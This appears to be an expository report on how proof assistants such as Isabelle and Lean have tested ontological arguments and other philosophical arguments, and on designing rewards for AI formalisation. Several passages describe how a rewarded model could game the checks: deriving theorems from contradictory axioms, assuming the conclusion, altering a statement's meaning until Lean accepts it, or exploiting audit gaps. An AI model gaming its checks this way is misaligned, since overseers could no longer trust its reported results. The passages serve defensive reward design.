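The last step of the argument relies on accessibility being symmetric. A Godlike being is possible, so for any world w, some world v accessible from w contains one. Since a Godlike being exists in v, one exists in every world accessible from v. If accessibility is symmetric, w is one of those worlds, so w contains a Godlike being too. This holds for every world w, so a Godlike being necessarily exists.

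The step fails without symmetry. Nitpick found a countermodel with two worlds, each accessible from itself. The second world is accessible from the first, but not the other way round. A Godlike being exists only in the second world, so in the first world it is possible that one exists, but none does. This is a countermodel in S4 as well as K, because its accessibility relation is reflexive and transitive, as S4 requires.

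Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo conclude that the criticism of S5 is "provably pointless". This holds for objections to the parts of S5 that the proof doesn't need. But someone who doubts that accessibility is symmetric can still reject the argument, and the proof shows which step depends on that assumption.

### Everything true becomes necessary

The axioms also imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, or p → □p for every proposition p. Most defenders of the argument don't want this consequence, which is called modal collapse. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel noticed it long before the provers confirmed it.

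Suppose it is raining. Then the Godlike being has the property of being such that it is raining, an odd property, but one the logic allows. Being Godlike is an essence of this being, so it necessarily implies all the being's properties, including this one. Since a Godlike being necessarily exists, it is necessarily raining. The same reasoning applies to every truth, including everything anyone has ever done, so some people read this result, called modal collapse, as an argument against free will. Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably welcomed modal collapse.

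Kirchner and colleagues compare two ways of avoiding the collapse. The philosopher C. Anthony Anderson allowed some properties to be neutral, meaning that neither they nor their negations are positive. He also redefined a Godlike being as one whose necessary properties are exactly the positive ones, and limited essence to necessary properties. A Godlike being may then have the property of being such that it is raining without its essence entailing that property. However, several Godlike beings may now exist that differ in their neutral properties.

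The logician Melvin Fitting kept Scott's axioms but applied "positive" to fixed collections of things instead of properties whose members can vary between worlds. If it is raining, everything has the property of being such that it is raining, so that property corresponds to the collection of all things. Something can belong to this collection in another world whether or not it is raining there, so the collapse doesn't follow. The drawback is an unusual notion of a positive property, since if honesty were positive in this sense, an honest person could not have been dishonest.

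Isabelle and its provers confirmed that both versions are valid, and Nitpick found models in which modal collapse fails. The two versions are also more alike than they look, because the positive collections in both form an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter is a family of sets that contains exactly one of each set and its complement. If it contains two sets, it also contains their intersection, and if it contains a set, it also contains any set that includes it.

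Benzmüller simplified the argument much further in *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022). It drops essence and necessary existence and needs only three axioms:

- Being different from oneself is not positive.
- Whatever a positive property implies, necessarily or just as things happen to be, is positive.
- The conjunction of any collection of positive properties is positive.

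By the third axiom, being Godlike is positive. Suppose some world contains no Godlike being. Every Godlike thing in that world is then different from itself, because there are none. By the second axiom, being different from oneself is therefore positive, which the first axiom rules out. So every world contains a Godlike being. The proof works in K and doesn't lead to modal collapse.

Suppose the pebble is grey in one world and white in another, each world is accessible from both, and a property is positive in a world exactly when the pebble has it there. All three axioms are then true, but the pebble is not necessarily grey, so the axioms do not lead to collapse. Benzmüller's argument is easier to check than Gödel's, but it is harder to see why anyone would accept its second axiom. Gödel's version of that axiom covers only what a positive property *necessarily* implies. On Benzmüller's version,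 if wisdom is positive in some world and all the wise people there happen to be bald, then baldness is positive there too.

### What Benzmüller and Scott added, and what followed

Earlier computer studies mostly used Scott's version of the argument. In 2025, Benzmüller and Scott formalised Gödel's manuscript as closely as they could. They found that his footnote about "any number of summands" matters. After they repaired the definition of essence, the provers couldn't show that a Godlike being is possible from the axiom about two properties. The provers succeeded once the axiom covered any collection of properties.

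They found a second way to remove the contradiction. It keeps Gödel's definition of essence but changes what it takes for one property to necessarily imply another, so that the empty property no longer implies every property.

Another experiment applied the argument to evil. If an Evil-like being is defined as having every property that isn't positive, it can't exist, because it would have to have the empty property. But if we rewrite all the axioms for negative properties, so that being Evil-like is negative, necessary existence is negative, and so on, the same proof shows that an Evil-like being necessarily exists and has the same properties as Gödel's Godlike being. Since the proof works whether we call the properties positive or negative, anyone who takes it as a proof of a *good* being needs a separate argument that the being is good.

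Benzmüller and Scott left three questions open, mainly about whether some versions of the argument work in S4. In July 2026, Benzmüller gave a talk suggesting that AI systems might help answer them, and proofs answering the S4 questions followed within a day. He didn't circulate them at first because they seemed to depend on propositions true in only one world. He then found proofs without such propositions, but these still dissatisfied him because they applied the conjunction axiom to an empty collection of properties.

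*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) uses the axiom that any conjunction of positive properties is positive to prove that a Godlike being is possible, without the axiom about what positive properties imply. The conjunction of no properties is a property that everything has, so this property is positive. Being Godlike is also positive, and so is any property that necessarily applies to the same things, because it counts as a conjunction of that one property. If a Godlike being were impossible, a property that nothing can have would apply to the same things, namely none, and would therefore be positive. But it is the negation of the property that everything has, and a property and its negation can't both be positive.

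Gödel presumably didn't intend his footnote to prove so much, so Benzmüller restricted the axiom to collections of at least two different properties. The answers to the three questions were still yes, although the version with the changed notion of implication needed a further adjustment.

### A paradox in Zalta's theory of objects

Computers have also exposed a problem in a whole philosophical theory. The philosopher Edward Zalta has spent decades developing a theory of abstract objects, such as numbers, possible worlds and fictional characters. The theory distinguishes two ways an object can relate to a property. An object exemplifies the properties it has in the ordinary sense. An abstract object can also encode properties, which means roughly that they belong to its description. Sherlock Holmes, for example, encodes being a detective but doesn't exemplify it.

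The theory's main axiom is generous. For any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties meeting that condition. With xF for "x encodes F" and A!x for "x is abstract", the axiom is

∃x(A!x ∧ ∀F(xF ↔ φ)),

where φ is the condition.

This leads to a paradox if we can define K, the property of encoding some property that one doesn't exemplify. By the axiom, some abstract object encodes K and nothing else. If it exemplifies K, it encodes some property that it doesn't exemplify. That property can only be K, so the object doesn't exemplify K. If it doesn't exemplify K, it encodes a property that it doesn't exemplify, so it does exemplify K.

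Zalta knew about this paradox and had blocked it with a rule that the definition of a property can't contain statements about encoding. While implementing the theory in Isabelle, Daniel Kirchner found a gap in the rule. A definition could contain a phrase of the form "the thing such that …", and that phrase could contain a statement about encoding, which could bring the paradox back.

Kirchner and colleagues repaired the theory by no longer assuming that every such definition picks out a property. Some don't, just as "the largest number" doesn't pick out a number. They could then drop the old rule. People can still write down the definition of K, but the theory proves that no such property exists.

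The implementation also led to new theorems. Zalta had shown that there must be at least six properties. In Kirchner's models, a property is a function that assigns a truth value to each combination of a thing and a world. The axioms require at least two things and two worlds, which makes four combinations and 2⁴ = 16 functions. That suggested there are at least 16 properties, and the researchers then proved it from the theory's axioms.

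The separate proof was necessary because a statement can be true in Kirchner's models without following from Zalta's axioms. Kirchner therefore added a layer to the implementation in which proofs can use only the theory's own axioms and rules. Anyone who rewards an AI model for proofs in an encoded theory needs a similar safeguard, or the AI may get credit for theorems that follow from the encoding but not from the theory.

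### What a training program could reward

The findings about Gödel's argument suggest four kinds of task:

| Task | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prove | Derive □∃x G(x) from Scott's axioms in S5 | A proof assistant accepts the proof |
| Refute | Derive a contradiction from the 1970 axioms, or find a countermodel to Scott's argument in S4 | A proof assistant accepts the derivation, or the axioms are true and the conclusion false in the proposed model |
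| Weaken the logic | Prove Scott's conclusion in KB | A proof assistant accepts the proof with only symmetry available |
| Drop a premise | Prove that a Godlike being is possible without the axiom about implication | A proof assistant accepts the proof with that axiom deleted |

Benzmüller's Lean version contains 294 theorems, along with 45 statements that he and Scott had either refuted or left open. Six automatic provers together solved 227 of the theorems within ten seconds each, and 232 within a minute, so the collection contains both easy and hard problems. One drawback is that the proofs are public, so a model may have seen them before.

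The collection also shows how simply rewarding proofs could go wrong. Of the 294 theorems, 24 start from the inconsistent 1970 axioms, from which any statement can be proved. A model could earn the reward on all 24 by deriving the contradiction and using it to prove the required theorem. It would learn something useful only if the task were to find the contradiction.

Refutation has the same weakness we saw with "unknown" answers in logic puzzles, because a failed search doesn't settle the question. Nitpick found countermodels to 35 of the 45 statements but returned no result for the other ten, all of which Benzmüller later proved. If someone had built an answer key in 2025 by marking statements unprovable when no proof had been found, the key would have been wrong on all ten.

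Lean has a command that lists every assumption a proof relies on, so a program could encourage weaker logics and fewer premises by giving more reward to proofs with shorter lists. But the list describes only one proof, and another proof of the same theorem may need fewer assumptions. Benzmüller and Scott reported that one version of the claim that a Godlike being is possible requires symmetry, but Benzmüller later found a proof that doesn't use it. To show that an assumption is indispensable, the AI would have to provide a countermodel in which all the other assumptions hold.

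The program must also specify which premises the model can use, or the model could produce the shortest list by assuming the conclusion. Benzmüller's simplified argument is a milder example of this problem, since it has fewer axioms than Scott's but one of them is much harder to believe.

### The division of labour

In 2014, software found the contradiction, the countermodels and many of the proofs. Researchers chose the argument, formalized it and decided to test Gödel's definition of essence as well as Scott's. They also made the problems small enough to solve. No prover could derive the conclusion in the modal logic KB from the full list of axioms and definitions, but LEO-II took at most a tenth of a second once the researchers supplied the intermediate theorems.

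The AI model Claude has since written the Lean version, including the proofs, in collaboration with Benzmüller. A program confirmed that 548 statements were identical to the Isabelle originals, and Lean checked the proofs.

In these studies, humans still mostly choose the questions and decide which answers to accept. Lean accepted the proofs that relied on a conjunction of no properties, but Benzmüller thought they were too easy to be convincing and changed the axiom. A reward based on Lean's verdict would have given those first proofs the maximum score, so training would not have pushed the model to find better ones.

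## Translating prose arguments into formulas

Gödel wrote his ontological argument in logical symbols, which made its premises fairly easy to enter into a proof assistant. Most philosophers write prose, so someone has to decide what their sentences mean before a program can check their arguments. A proof assistant such as Lean works only with the formulas, so it can't confirm that they match what the author meant.

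### Spinoza on substances that share an attribute

Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677) looks like a promising text for a machine because he set it out like a geometry book, with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions. He defines a substance as something that exists in itself and can be conceived without conceiving of anything else. Its attributes, such as thought or extension, are what the intellect perceives as its essence. Its modes are its particular states. In Proposition V of Part I, he claims that two or more substances can't have the same nature or attribute. He later uses this to argue that God is the only substance.

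Spinoza argues that two distinct substances must differ in their attributes or in their modes. A substance is prior to its modes, so we can set the modes aside. That leaves only attributes, and he concludes that no two substances have the same attribute.

In 1984, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett objected that the earlier steps, even if granted, show only that two substances can't have *all* their attributes in common. Two substances might share one attribute and differ in another. Michael Della Rocca defended Spinoza in 2008 by appealing to the principle of sufficient reason, according to which every fact has an explanation. If two substances are distinct, something must explain why, and only a difference in attributes could do so.

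*Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (Nakamura 2026) turned this dispute into a question about which claims follow from which assumptions. It starts with undefined predicates, such as "is in itself" and "is conceived through itself", and builds Spinoza's definitions from them. The base axioms include Spinoza's own, such as that everything is either in itself or in something else, and assumptions he seems to rely on without stating, such as that nothing is both.

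To represent Della Rocca's reading, Nakamura adds the principle that distinct substances differ in at least one attribute:

∀s∀t((Substance(s) ∧ Substance(t) ∧ s ≠ t) → ∃a ¬(Attribute(a, s) ↔ Attribute(a, t)))

Proposition V becomes the claim that substances sharing any attribute are identical:

∀s∀t∀a((Attribute(a, s) ∧ Attribute(a, t)) → s = t)

Part of this follows from the added principle. Suppose two distinct substances share every attribute. By the principle, one has an attribute that the other lacks, which contradicts the assumption. So substances that share all their attributes are identical. The Lean proof takes six lines, and its conclusion is exactly what Bennett said the argument could establish.

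The principle doesn't prove Proposition V. Nakamura's countermodel consists of two substances and two attributes. Both substances have the first attribute, but only one has the second. The substances therefore differ in an attribute, as the principle requires. But they are distinct substances that share an attribute, so Proposition V is false in this model.

### What the countermodel leaves open

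The countermodel rules out one added principle, and Nakamura doesn't claim that Bennett was right about every possible defence of Spinoza. A defender could say that this principle leaves out part of Della Rocca's case, since Della Rocca also replied to the objection that substances might share only some of their attributes. The paper also doesn't test a different defence by Don Garrett.

It also doesn't test the full principle of sufficient reason, which is hard to write as a formula. One candidate, "any two distinct things differ in some property", would add nothing as an axiom, because Lean can prove it without Spinoza's axioms. Being identical to the first thing is a property that the first thing has and the second lacks. A stronger version would have to specify which properties count, and that requires more metaphysics.

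The countermodel also doesn't satisfy every base axiom. One axiom requires every attribute to be conceived through itself, and another requires whatever is conceived through itself to be in itself. Anything that meets both conditions is a substance by definition, so these axioms imply that every attribute is a substance, but the countermodel's attributes aren't. Nakamura expects that a more elaborate model would satisfy the remaining axioms, but hasn't built one.

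We can easily satisfy these two axioms by letting all four things be substances and counting each one among its own attributes. No two of them then have exactly the same attributes, and the original two still share one. But this is a strange model of Spinoza's world, since Nakamura describes Spinoza's attributes as aspects of a substance's essence, not as separate objects. The translation causes this problem, because every model of these axioms contains attributes that are substances.

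Another choice is how to read *sive* in Spinoza's phrase *naturae sive attributi*, "nature or attribute". The word can introduce either another name for the same thing or an alternative. Scholars can disagree about which reading is right, and Lean can check either one. Nakamura treats "same nature" and "same attribute" as equivalent. If they differ, Proposition V contains two claims, and the countermodel applies only to the one about attributes.

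### Formalise, test, revise, repeat

In *A Case Study on Computational Hermeneutics*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use the checker to help choose a reading of an argument. They translate the argument, test whether it is valid, and if it isn't, revise the translation or add unstated premises and test again. A prover makes it practical to try hundreds of versions, rather than the few a philosopher could try with pen and paper.

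One example is an ontological argument by the philosopher E. J. Lowe. It begins with necessary abstract beings, such as numbers, which exist in every possible world. Every abstract being depends for its existence on something, and ultimately on something independent. A dependent being's existence also needs an explanation, which only something it depends on can provide. A contingent being, one that might not have existed, can't explain a necessary one. Lowe defines God as a necessary concrete being and concludes that such a being exists.

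The first translation had consistent premises, but the conclusion didn't follow. Nitpick found a countermodel in which something abstract in one world was concrete in another, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the premise that abstract things are necessarily abstract. A later countermodel contained concrete things that didn't exist, so they added the premise that whatever is concrete exists. With these two premises and symmetric accessibility between worlds, a prover derived Lowe's conclusion. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller present all three as unstated assumptions on which the argument depends.

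However, the repaired argument also implies that every concrete thing is God, even a pebble. If a concrete pebble were abstract in some accessible world, it would be abstract in every world accessible from there. Because accessibility is symmetric, those worlds include the one we started in, where the pebble is concrete. So the pebble is concrete, and therefore exists, in every accessible world. That makes it a necessary concrete being, which is how Lowe defines God.

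Fuenmayor and Benzmüller routinely check that their premises don't make an argument trivial. They confirmed that these premises don't imply that everything exists necessarily or that every truth is necessary. Neither test reveals that the premises rule out contingent concrete beings, such as a pebble, because the premises still allow contingent abstract things. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller would have found the problem by using Nitpick to search for a model with a contingent concrete being, which Lowe thought possible.

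One of Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's later versions uses a definition that Lowe offered only as an illustration: if one thing depends on another, then necessarily the first exists only if the second does. A number exists in every world, so the independent concrete being it depends on must too. This version needs no premises about explanation. Another version treats explanation as the reverse of dependence. Lowe had explicitly denied this, but Fuenmayor and Benzmüller think this version may be the closest to his original. A third treats "necessary" as an ordinary predicate and needs no modal logic.

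### Could a program score the revision?

Six of the seven rounds ended with a valid argument, so validity alone couldn't identify the best reading. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller rely on the principle of charity, under which an interpreter presumes that the author reasoned well. They also want premises that are consistent, simple and plausible from the author's point of view, and that don't assume the conclusion. They stop when changes no longer improve the overall fit, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

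A program can score some of this by checking validity and consistency, counting the added premises, and testing whether any conclusion on a list of unwanted conclusions follows. People still have to write the list and decide whether Lowe would have accepted each added premise.

The logicians Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda have proposed criteria that come closer to a score for the translation itself. They hold that a formula adequately translates a sentence only if the valid arguments containing the formula correspond to prose arguments that seem correct. They consider a translation better if it captures more of the correct prose arguments that use the sentence.

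To turn this into a reward, people could label a set of short prose arguments as good or bad, and a program could count how often the formal versions match the labels. "This pebble is concrete, so it exists necessarily" would get the label "bad", and the repaired version of Lowe's argument would lose a point because it makes that inference valid. The method would work less well where philosophers disagree about the labels, as Spinoza's defenders and Bennett would about "these substances share an attribute, so they are identical".

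### Language models that fill the gaps

Language models can now do much of the translating, including adding unstated premises, which Xu and colleagues call soft unification. In one of their examples, the premises are that Harry read a book and that people who read books will be smart. To conclude that Harry will be smart, the model must add that Harry is a person.

If Isabelle still rejects a step, the model can use the error messages to revise its assumptions and reasoning until the step passes or the model reaches a limit. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use a similar loop, but they also search for unwanted consequences. Without that search, a model could, for example, make Spinoza's proof valid by assuming that substances can't share an attribute, which is the point in dispute.

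The translator also needs to know how charitable to be. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) raises the same problem for statements about computer code. Someone writing documentation may want the reading that makes the statement true of the code, whereas someone looking for bugs may want the reading that exposes a failure. Likewise, a model helping to defend Spinoza should look for missing premises, and one assessing his proof as written should report that they are missing.

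### Statements that type-check but mean the wrong thing

Lean type-checks each statement, confirming that its symbols fit together grammatically. An earlier draft of Nakamura's work contained a theorem named as if it showed that Proposition V couldn't be derived from the added principle, but its content was just "True", which Lean accepts immediately. Nakamura replaced the theorem with the countermodel.

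Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give a less obvious example from mathematics. The sentence is "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." They compare three translations, all of which type-check:

- On any non-empty compact set, some point has a value at least as high as every other point's.
- The same claim, but without "non-empty".
- On any non-empty compact set, for every point there is some point whose value is at least as high.

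The last is trivial because each point's value is at least as high as itself. The second is false because an empty set has no maximum, yet it is the most literal translation, since the English sentence doesn't include the condition that the set is non-empty. Mathematicians know to add that condition, but philosophers often disagree about which conditions an author took for granted.

Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, distinguish whether a translation preserves meaning from the computable test used as a proxy. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how much the two can differ when the test is whether Lean accepts the statement. They asked models to translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it and two language models,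 GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample, this rule agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced statements that Lean accepted 87.2% of the time, but only 57.7% also satisfied the two judges. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real mistakes. Lean's error messages helped the agent write acceptable code more than they helped it preserve meaning. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that Lean accepted, 45 of which also passed the judges, and with error messages those numbers rose to 203 and 127. A model rewarded for satisfying Lean could likewise change a statement's meaning until Lean accepts it.

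Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had about 83% of their translations accepted without using tools, and a review of the 54 rejected ones attributed only four to translation errors. The judge, GPT-5.2, had become the main source of mistakes. If a fraction e of translations are wrong, and the judge rejects a fraction f of the good ones and accepts a fraction m of the bad ones, then

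share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) ÷ (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose a judge rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of all translations are wrong, 79% of those it rejects are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%, and a reward based on this judge would mostly penalise correct translations.

Small specialised models still often mistranslate harder mathematics. *MathForm* (2026) reports that two human experts judged its 8-billion-parameter model's translations faithful for 77% of problems in one set and 42% in a harder one. Most of these tests cover statements whose terms already have agreed definitions. *MathAtlas* (2026) notes that earlier measures of faithfulness didn't cover definitions, which are often what philosophers disagree about.

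### Reconstructing moral arguments

Before anyone can formalise an argument, they have to find its premises and conclusion. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on this step in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* They used a language model to extract arguments from three *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Experts then removed about a third of the arguments because the paraphrase was unfaithful, the premises didn't support the conclusion, or the conclusion was trivial.

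The models then had to recover either the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion, usually with the original passage provided. In one case, the premises are that refusing to plug into a machine offering maximum pleasure isn't irrational, that refusing would be irrational if only pleasure and pain mattered, and that friendship and knowledge have intrinsic value. The conclusion is that pleasure isn't the only thing with intrinsic value.

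Another language model compared the answers with the reference arguments and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's claims that are right (precision) with the share of the reference claims it found (recall). The twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect.

Kierans and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to the format of the answers. The prompt asked for all the conclusions the premises supported, but the reference contained only one. A model that listed four conclusions, including the one in the reference, had a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.4. Models also lost points for splitting a reference claim into two correct halves.

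In follow-up tests with five models, Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66 when it was told how many premises to find. With the best prompt for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68 overall, but choosing the best prompt after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. When Kierans and colleagues gave every model the same improved instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. So format explains a good part of the low scores, but the test doesn't show how much of the rest reflects poor reasoning. The judging model agreed only moderately with a human rater, and nobody has measured how well philosophers would do.

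Removing the source passage made little difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better without it. The models could probably reconstruct these well-known arguments from memory. Testing whether a model can interpret a philosopher's text would require arguments the model hasn't seen, preferably ones where the obvious reconstruction is wrong.

### Three remedies and where they fail

One way to check a translation is to have a model turn the formula back into prose and compare the result with the original. Mohammad and Sheikh tried this on Lean statements whose meaning they had deliberately changed. The method caught 59% of the changed statements, at a setting that wrongly flagged 3% of faithful ones. Type-checking caught 11% at a similar false-alarm rate.

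Translating a formula back into prose can hide a mistake. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a textbook takes a non-empty set of matrices that contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each, and concludes that the set contains the identity matrix. In Lean's mathematical library, the "inverse" of a matrix with no inverse is the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions and the conclusion is false. But the formula still reads naturally as "closed under products and inverses". Similarly, if a model translates Nakamura's version of Proposition V back as "same nature or attribute", the ambiguity returns and nobody sees that the formula had resolved it.

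Mohammad and Sheikh's own method compares consequences instead of wording. It generates statements that should or shouldn't follow from the original, then tests which ones follow from the formula. This caught 90% of the altered statements, but it missed a translation that replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups but whose elements need not have inverses. The original theorem was that if a homomorphism, a map that preserves the group operation, sends only the identity to the identity, then it never sends two elements to the same place. Mohammad and Sheikh classify the change as a difference in convention, but it makes the theorem false. For example, addition maps pairs of natural numbers to their sums, and only (0, 0) goes to 0, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) both go to 1.

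Another remedy is to collect several translations and trust them if they agree. Lean can prove that two formulas are equivalent even when they look different. Zhang and colleagues tested 183 pairs of accepted translations and proved 62% equivalent. They found no proof for the rest, which may or may not be equivalent. Models can also agree because they make the same mistakes, so ten models that all take *sive* to mean "that is" don't provide ten independent reasons to read Spinoza that way. Gemini accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so requiring both models to accept a translation added very little.

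The third remedy is expert review, which is slow and not very consistent. On a set of translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, pairs of Zhang and colleagues' human reviewers agreed about 70% to 75% of the time. Three reviewers gave the matrix translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Most reviewers also missed two errors that Lean later confirmed, including an omitted condition that made the statement false. In philosophy, experts may disagree without any of them having made a mistake. For example, Bennett, Garrett and Della Rocca, all experts on Spinoza, disagree about what he was committed to.

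*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) handles ambiguity by fixing the interpretation in advance. Its 460 mathematical test items come with the relevant context and, where necessary, assumptions that specify one reading. A judge then compares the prose and the formula phrase by phrase. A philosophical version could ask a model to formalise Spinoza's Proposition V twice, once on the reading where "nature" and "attribute" mean the same thing and once on the other reading. Reviewers could then agree that each translation was faithful to its reading, even if they disagreed about what Spinoza meant.

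## Proofs that pass the checker and establish little

Lean or Isabelle may accept a proof that establishes nothing of philosophical value, even when every formula means what the author intended. The premises may contradict each other, the definitions may contain the conclusion, one premise may be as strong as the conclusion, or the theorem may be trivial. A model rewarded only for accepted proofs could score well in any of these ways.

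### Premises that contradict each other

Contradictory premises, such as Gödel's 1970 axioms, imply everything. To see why, suppose they imply both that grass suffers and that it doesn't. If grass suffers, then it is also true that grass suffers or the moon is made of cheese. But grass doesn't suffer, so the moon is made of cheese. The same steps prove that the moon is not made of cheese, and a program that only checks proofs would reward both proofs.

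There is a more recent case in Isabelle's public archive of formal proofs. Kim (2026), in *Formal Verification of Axiom-Free Gödelian Ontological Argument and Trinity Necessity Proof*, argues that there must be exactly three maximal grounds, or truths so certain that nobody could conceive of a more certain one. Kim reads this as a proof of the Trinity. The argument works by elimination, and its final theorem makes these assumptions:

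- At least one maximal ground exists.
- If one exists, then the number is one, two, three, or four or more.
- The number is not one, not two, and not four or more.

The entry concludes that the number of grounds is three. Under Kim's definition, none of the three may support another on its own. Since every proposition supports itself, the three must all be different. But in the entry's main file, *Axiom_Free_Ontological_Trinity*, propositions are truth values, and there are only two, true and false, so there can't be three different grounds. The assumptions are therefore inconsistent, and they also prove that the number isn't three. The encoding of Gödel's argument avoids this problem because its propositions are functions from possible worlds to truth values.

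To guard against this, a training program could reward a proof only if a model finder finds a situation in which all its premises are true. Kim's theorem would get no reward, because no such situation exists.

The model finder has to test the premises the theorem uses. Kim ran Nitpick, and *Diagnostics_Nitpick* reports a model with three grounds. However, that test uses a separate collection of three propositions and lets "and" stand for any operation. In Nitpick's model, "A and B" is C, "B and C" is A, and "C and A" is B, so "A and B" doesn't imply A.

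Other tests in the same file use Nitpick to search for models with one, two, three or four maximal items. The tests for one, two and four also require the statement "False" to be true, which is impossible, so Nitpick could not have found a model. The test for three requires "God exists" instead, and Nitpick finds a model. The file presents the failed search for four as evidence against four.

This requirement also excludes consistent premises that have only infinite models, but a training program can do without those problems if it has plenty of others.

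### Three by definition

Kim's case against one and two grounds uses another collection of propositions, which can have more than two members. It depends on links, which Kim defines as two grounds jointly supporting a third, all different from one another. Kim assumes that nobody has refuted the existence of a link, and rejects any number of grounds that would make links impossible. This rules out one and two, because a link needs three grounds. If Kim had defined a link as three grounds jointly supporting a fourth, the same proof would have ruled out three as well.

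The assumption that nobody has refuted the existence of a link is stronger than it sounds, because in this setting it implies that a link exists. Kim also assumes that "False" counts as refuted, and in Isabelle's logic all false statements are equal to "False". If there were no links, "a link exists" would be equal to "False" and would therefore count as refuted. So by assuming that it isn't refuted, Kim has already assumed that there are at least three grounds.

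The final lemma against four or more grounds assumes only that there are not four or more. A longer argument earlier in the file is meant to show that adding another maximal ground to an existing pair contributes nothing new. But it implies that all such additions are equivalent, and a lemma in the file rules out three distinct ones in the same way as four.

Isabelle verified that Kim's conclusions follow from these definitions and assumptions, and Kim is right that the entry adds no axioms. But a premise can be an assumption of the theorem instead of an axiom. A theorem that assumes there are three grounds, for example, can conclude that there are three grounds without adding any axioms.

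The ban can have gaps. Isabelle stores definitions as axioms, so the entry's automated check, *Axiom_And_Assumption_Audit*, ignores anything whose name ends in "_def". An axiom called "god_exists_def" would pass. Another part of the audit is supposed to list assumptions, but it checks only names beginning with "Verification_of", and nothing in the entry has such a name. If a model could earn rewards by exploiting gaps like these, training would reinforce that behavior.

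It is safer for the training program to supply the definitions and the full statement of the theorem, leaving the AI to write only the proof. If the AI has to write definitions too, the program can search for a case that fits them but makes the conclusion false. *Diagnostics_Nitpick* includes such a test. Nitpick found one model with the threefold structure and another without it, and according to the file, the definitions alone don't force the structure to exist. A program could also change one part of a definition at a time and see how the conclusion changes. For example, changing the number of grounds in a link would quickly show where the number three came from.

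### Anselm's argument from a single premise

Anselm understood God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived. He argued that if this being existed only in the understanding, we could conceive of something greater, namely the same being existing in reality. He concluded that it must exist in reality.

In 1991, Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta reconstructed the argument with three premises. Let C(x) mean that x is conceivable, G(x, y) that x is greater than y, and E(x) that x exists in reality. Let g be "the conceivable thing than which nothing conceivable is greater". The premises are:

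- Some conceivable thing has nothing conceivable greater than it: ∃x(C(x) ∧ ¬∃y(G(y, x) ∧ C(y)))
- Of any two different things, one is greater than the other: ∀x∀y(G(x, y) ∨ G(y, x) ∨ x = y)
- If g doesn't exist in reality, something conceivable is greater than g: ¬E(g) → ∃y(G(y, g) ∧ C(y))

Here ∃x covers everything we can talk about, whether or not it exists in reality. The first two premises ensure that exactly one thing fits the description of g, so nothing conceivable is greater than g. If g didn't exist in reality, the third premise would imply that something conceivable is greater than g, which is a contradiction, so g exists in reality.

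Oppenheimer and Zalta later gave the argument to Prover9, an automatic prover for first-order logic, and its proof didn't use the first two premises. Studying that proof led them to an argument that needs only the third premise. Suppose g doesn't exist in reality. By the premise, something conceivable is greater than g. In their logic, a simple statement about "the such-and-such" is true only if exactly one thing fits the description. So g fits its description, which means nothing conceivable is greater than g, a contradiction. In *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011), they wrote that reducing the argument to one premise makes it easier to focus on whether the argument is sound.

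Paweł Garbacz objected in 2012 that the reduction from three premises to one came from the way Oppenheimer and Zalta had translated the ontological argument for Prover9, which has no notation for "the such-and-such". In *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017), Oppenheimer and Zalta accept much of this. They had used the same formula for two different claims about descriptions, which made the proof too easy. With a more faithful translation, Prover9 needs all three premises. They maintain that the one-premise argument is valid in their original logic, though it isn't the proof Prover9 found.

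If nothing fits the description of g, the third premise is false in the original logic, because nothing can then be greater than g. In the corrected translation, the premise is only that anything fitting the description has something greater than it, unless something that fits exists in reality. This is automatically true if nothing fits, so the corrected premise can't establish God's existence by itself.

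*Anselm's God in Isabelle/HOL* (Blumson 2026) makes the hidden assumption explicit. Nitpick found a countermodel to the one-premise argument until Blumson specified that "greater than" is a simple predicate, so that it can't apply to a description that nothing fits. The shorter argument therefore has fewer premises about God but more assumptions about logic. It does avoid the premise that no two things are equally great, which is implausible because, as Blumson points out, two different people may be equally great.

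Blumson also shows that the remaining premise is equivalent to the conclusion. The premise implies that God exists, as we have just seen. Conversely, if God exists, the premise is true because its "if" part is false. An atheist might therefore reject the premise as begging the question.

The computer scientist John Rushby makes a similar complaint about his own version of the argument, which he checked in the proof assistant PVS. It assumes that things can be ranked, that there is a greatest one, that something exists in reality, and that whatever exists in reality is greater than whatever doesn't. In *Computational Metaphysics*, Rushby calls the argument "very close to circular" and says that slight variants are circular. He showed that the assumptions are consistent by giving a model in which the things are natural numbers, smaller numbers count as greater, only numbers below 4 exist in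 reality, and God is zero.

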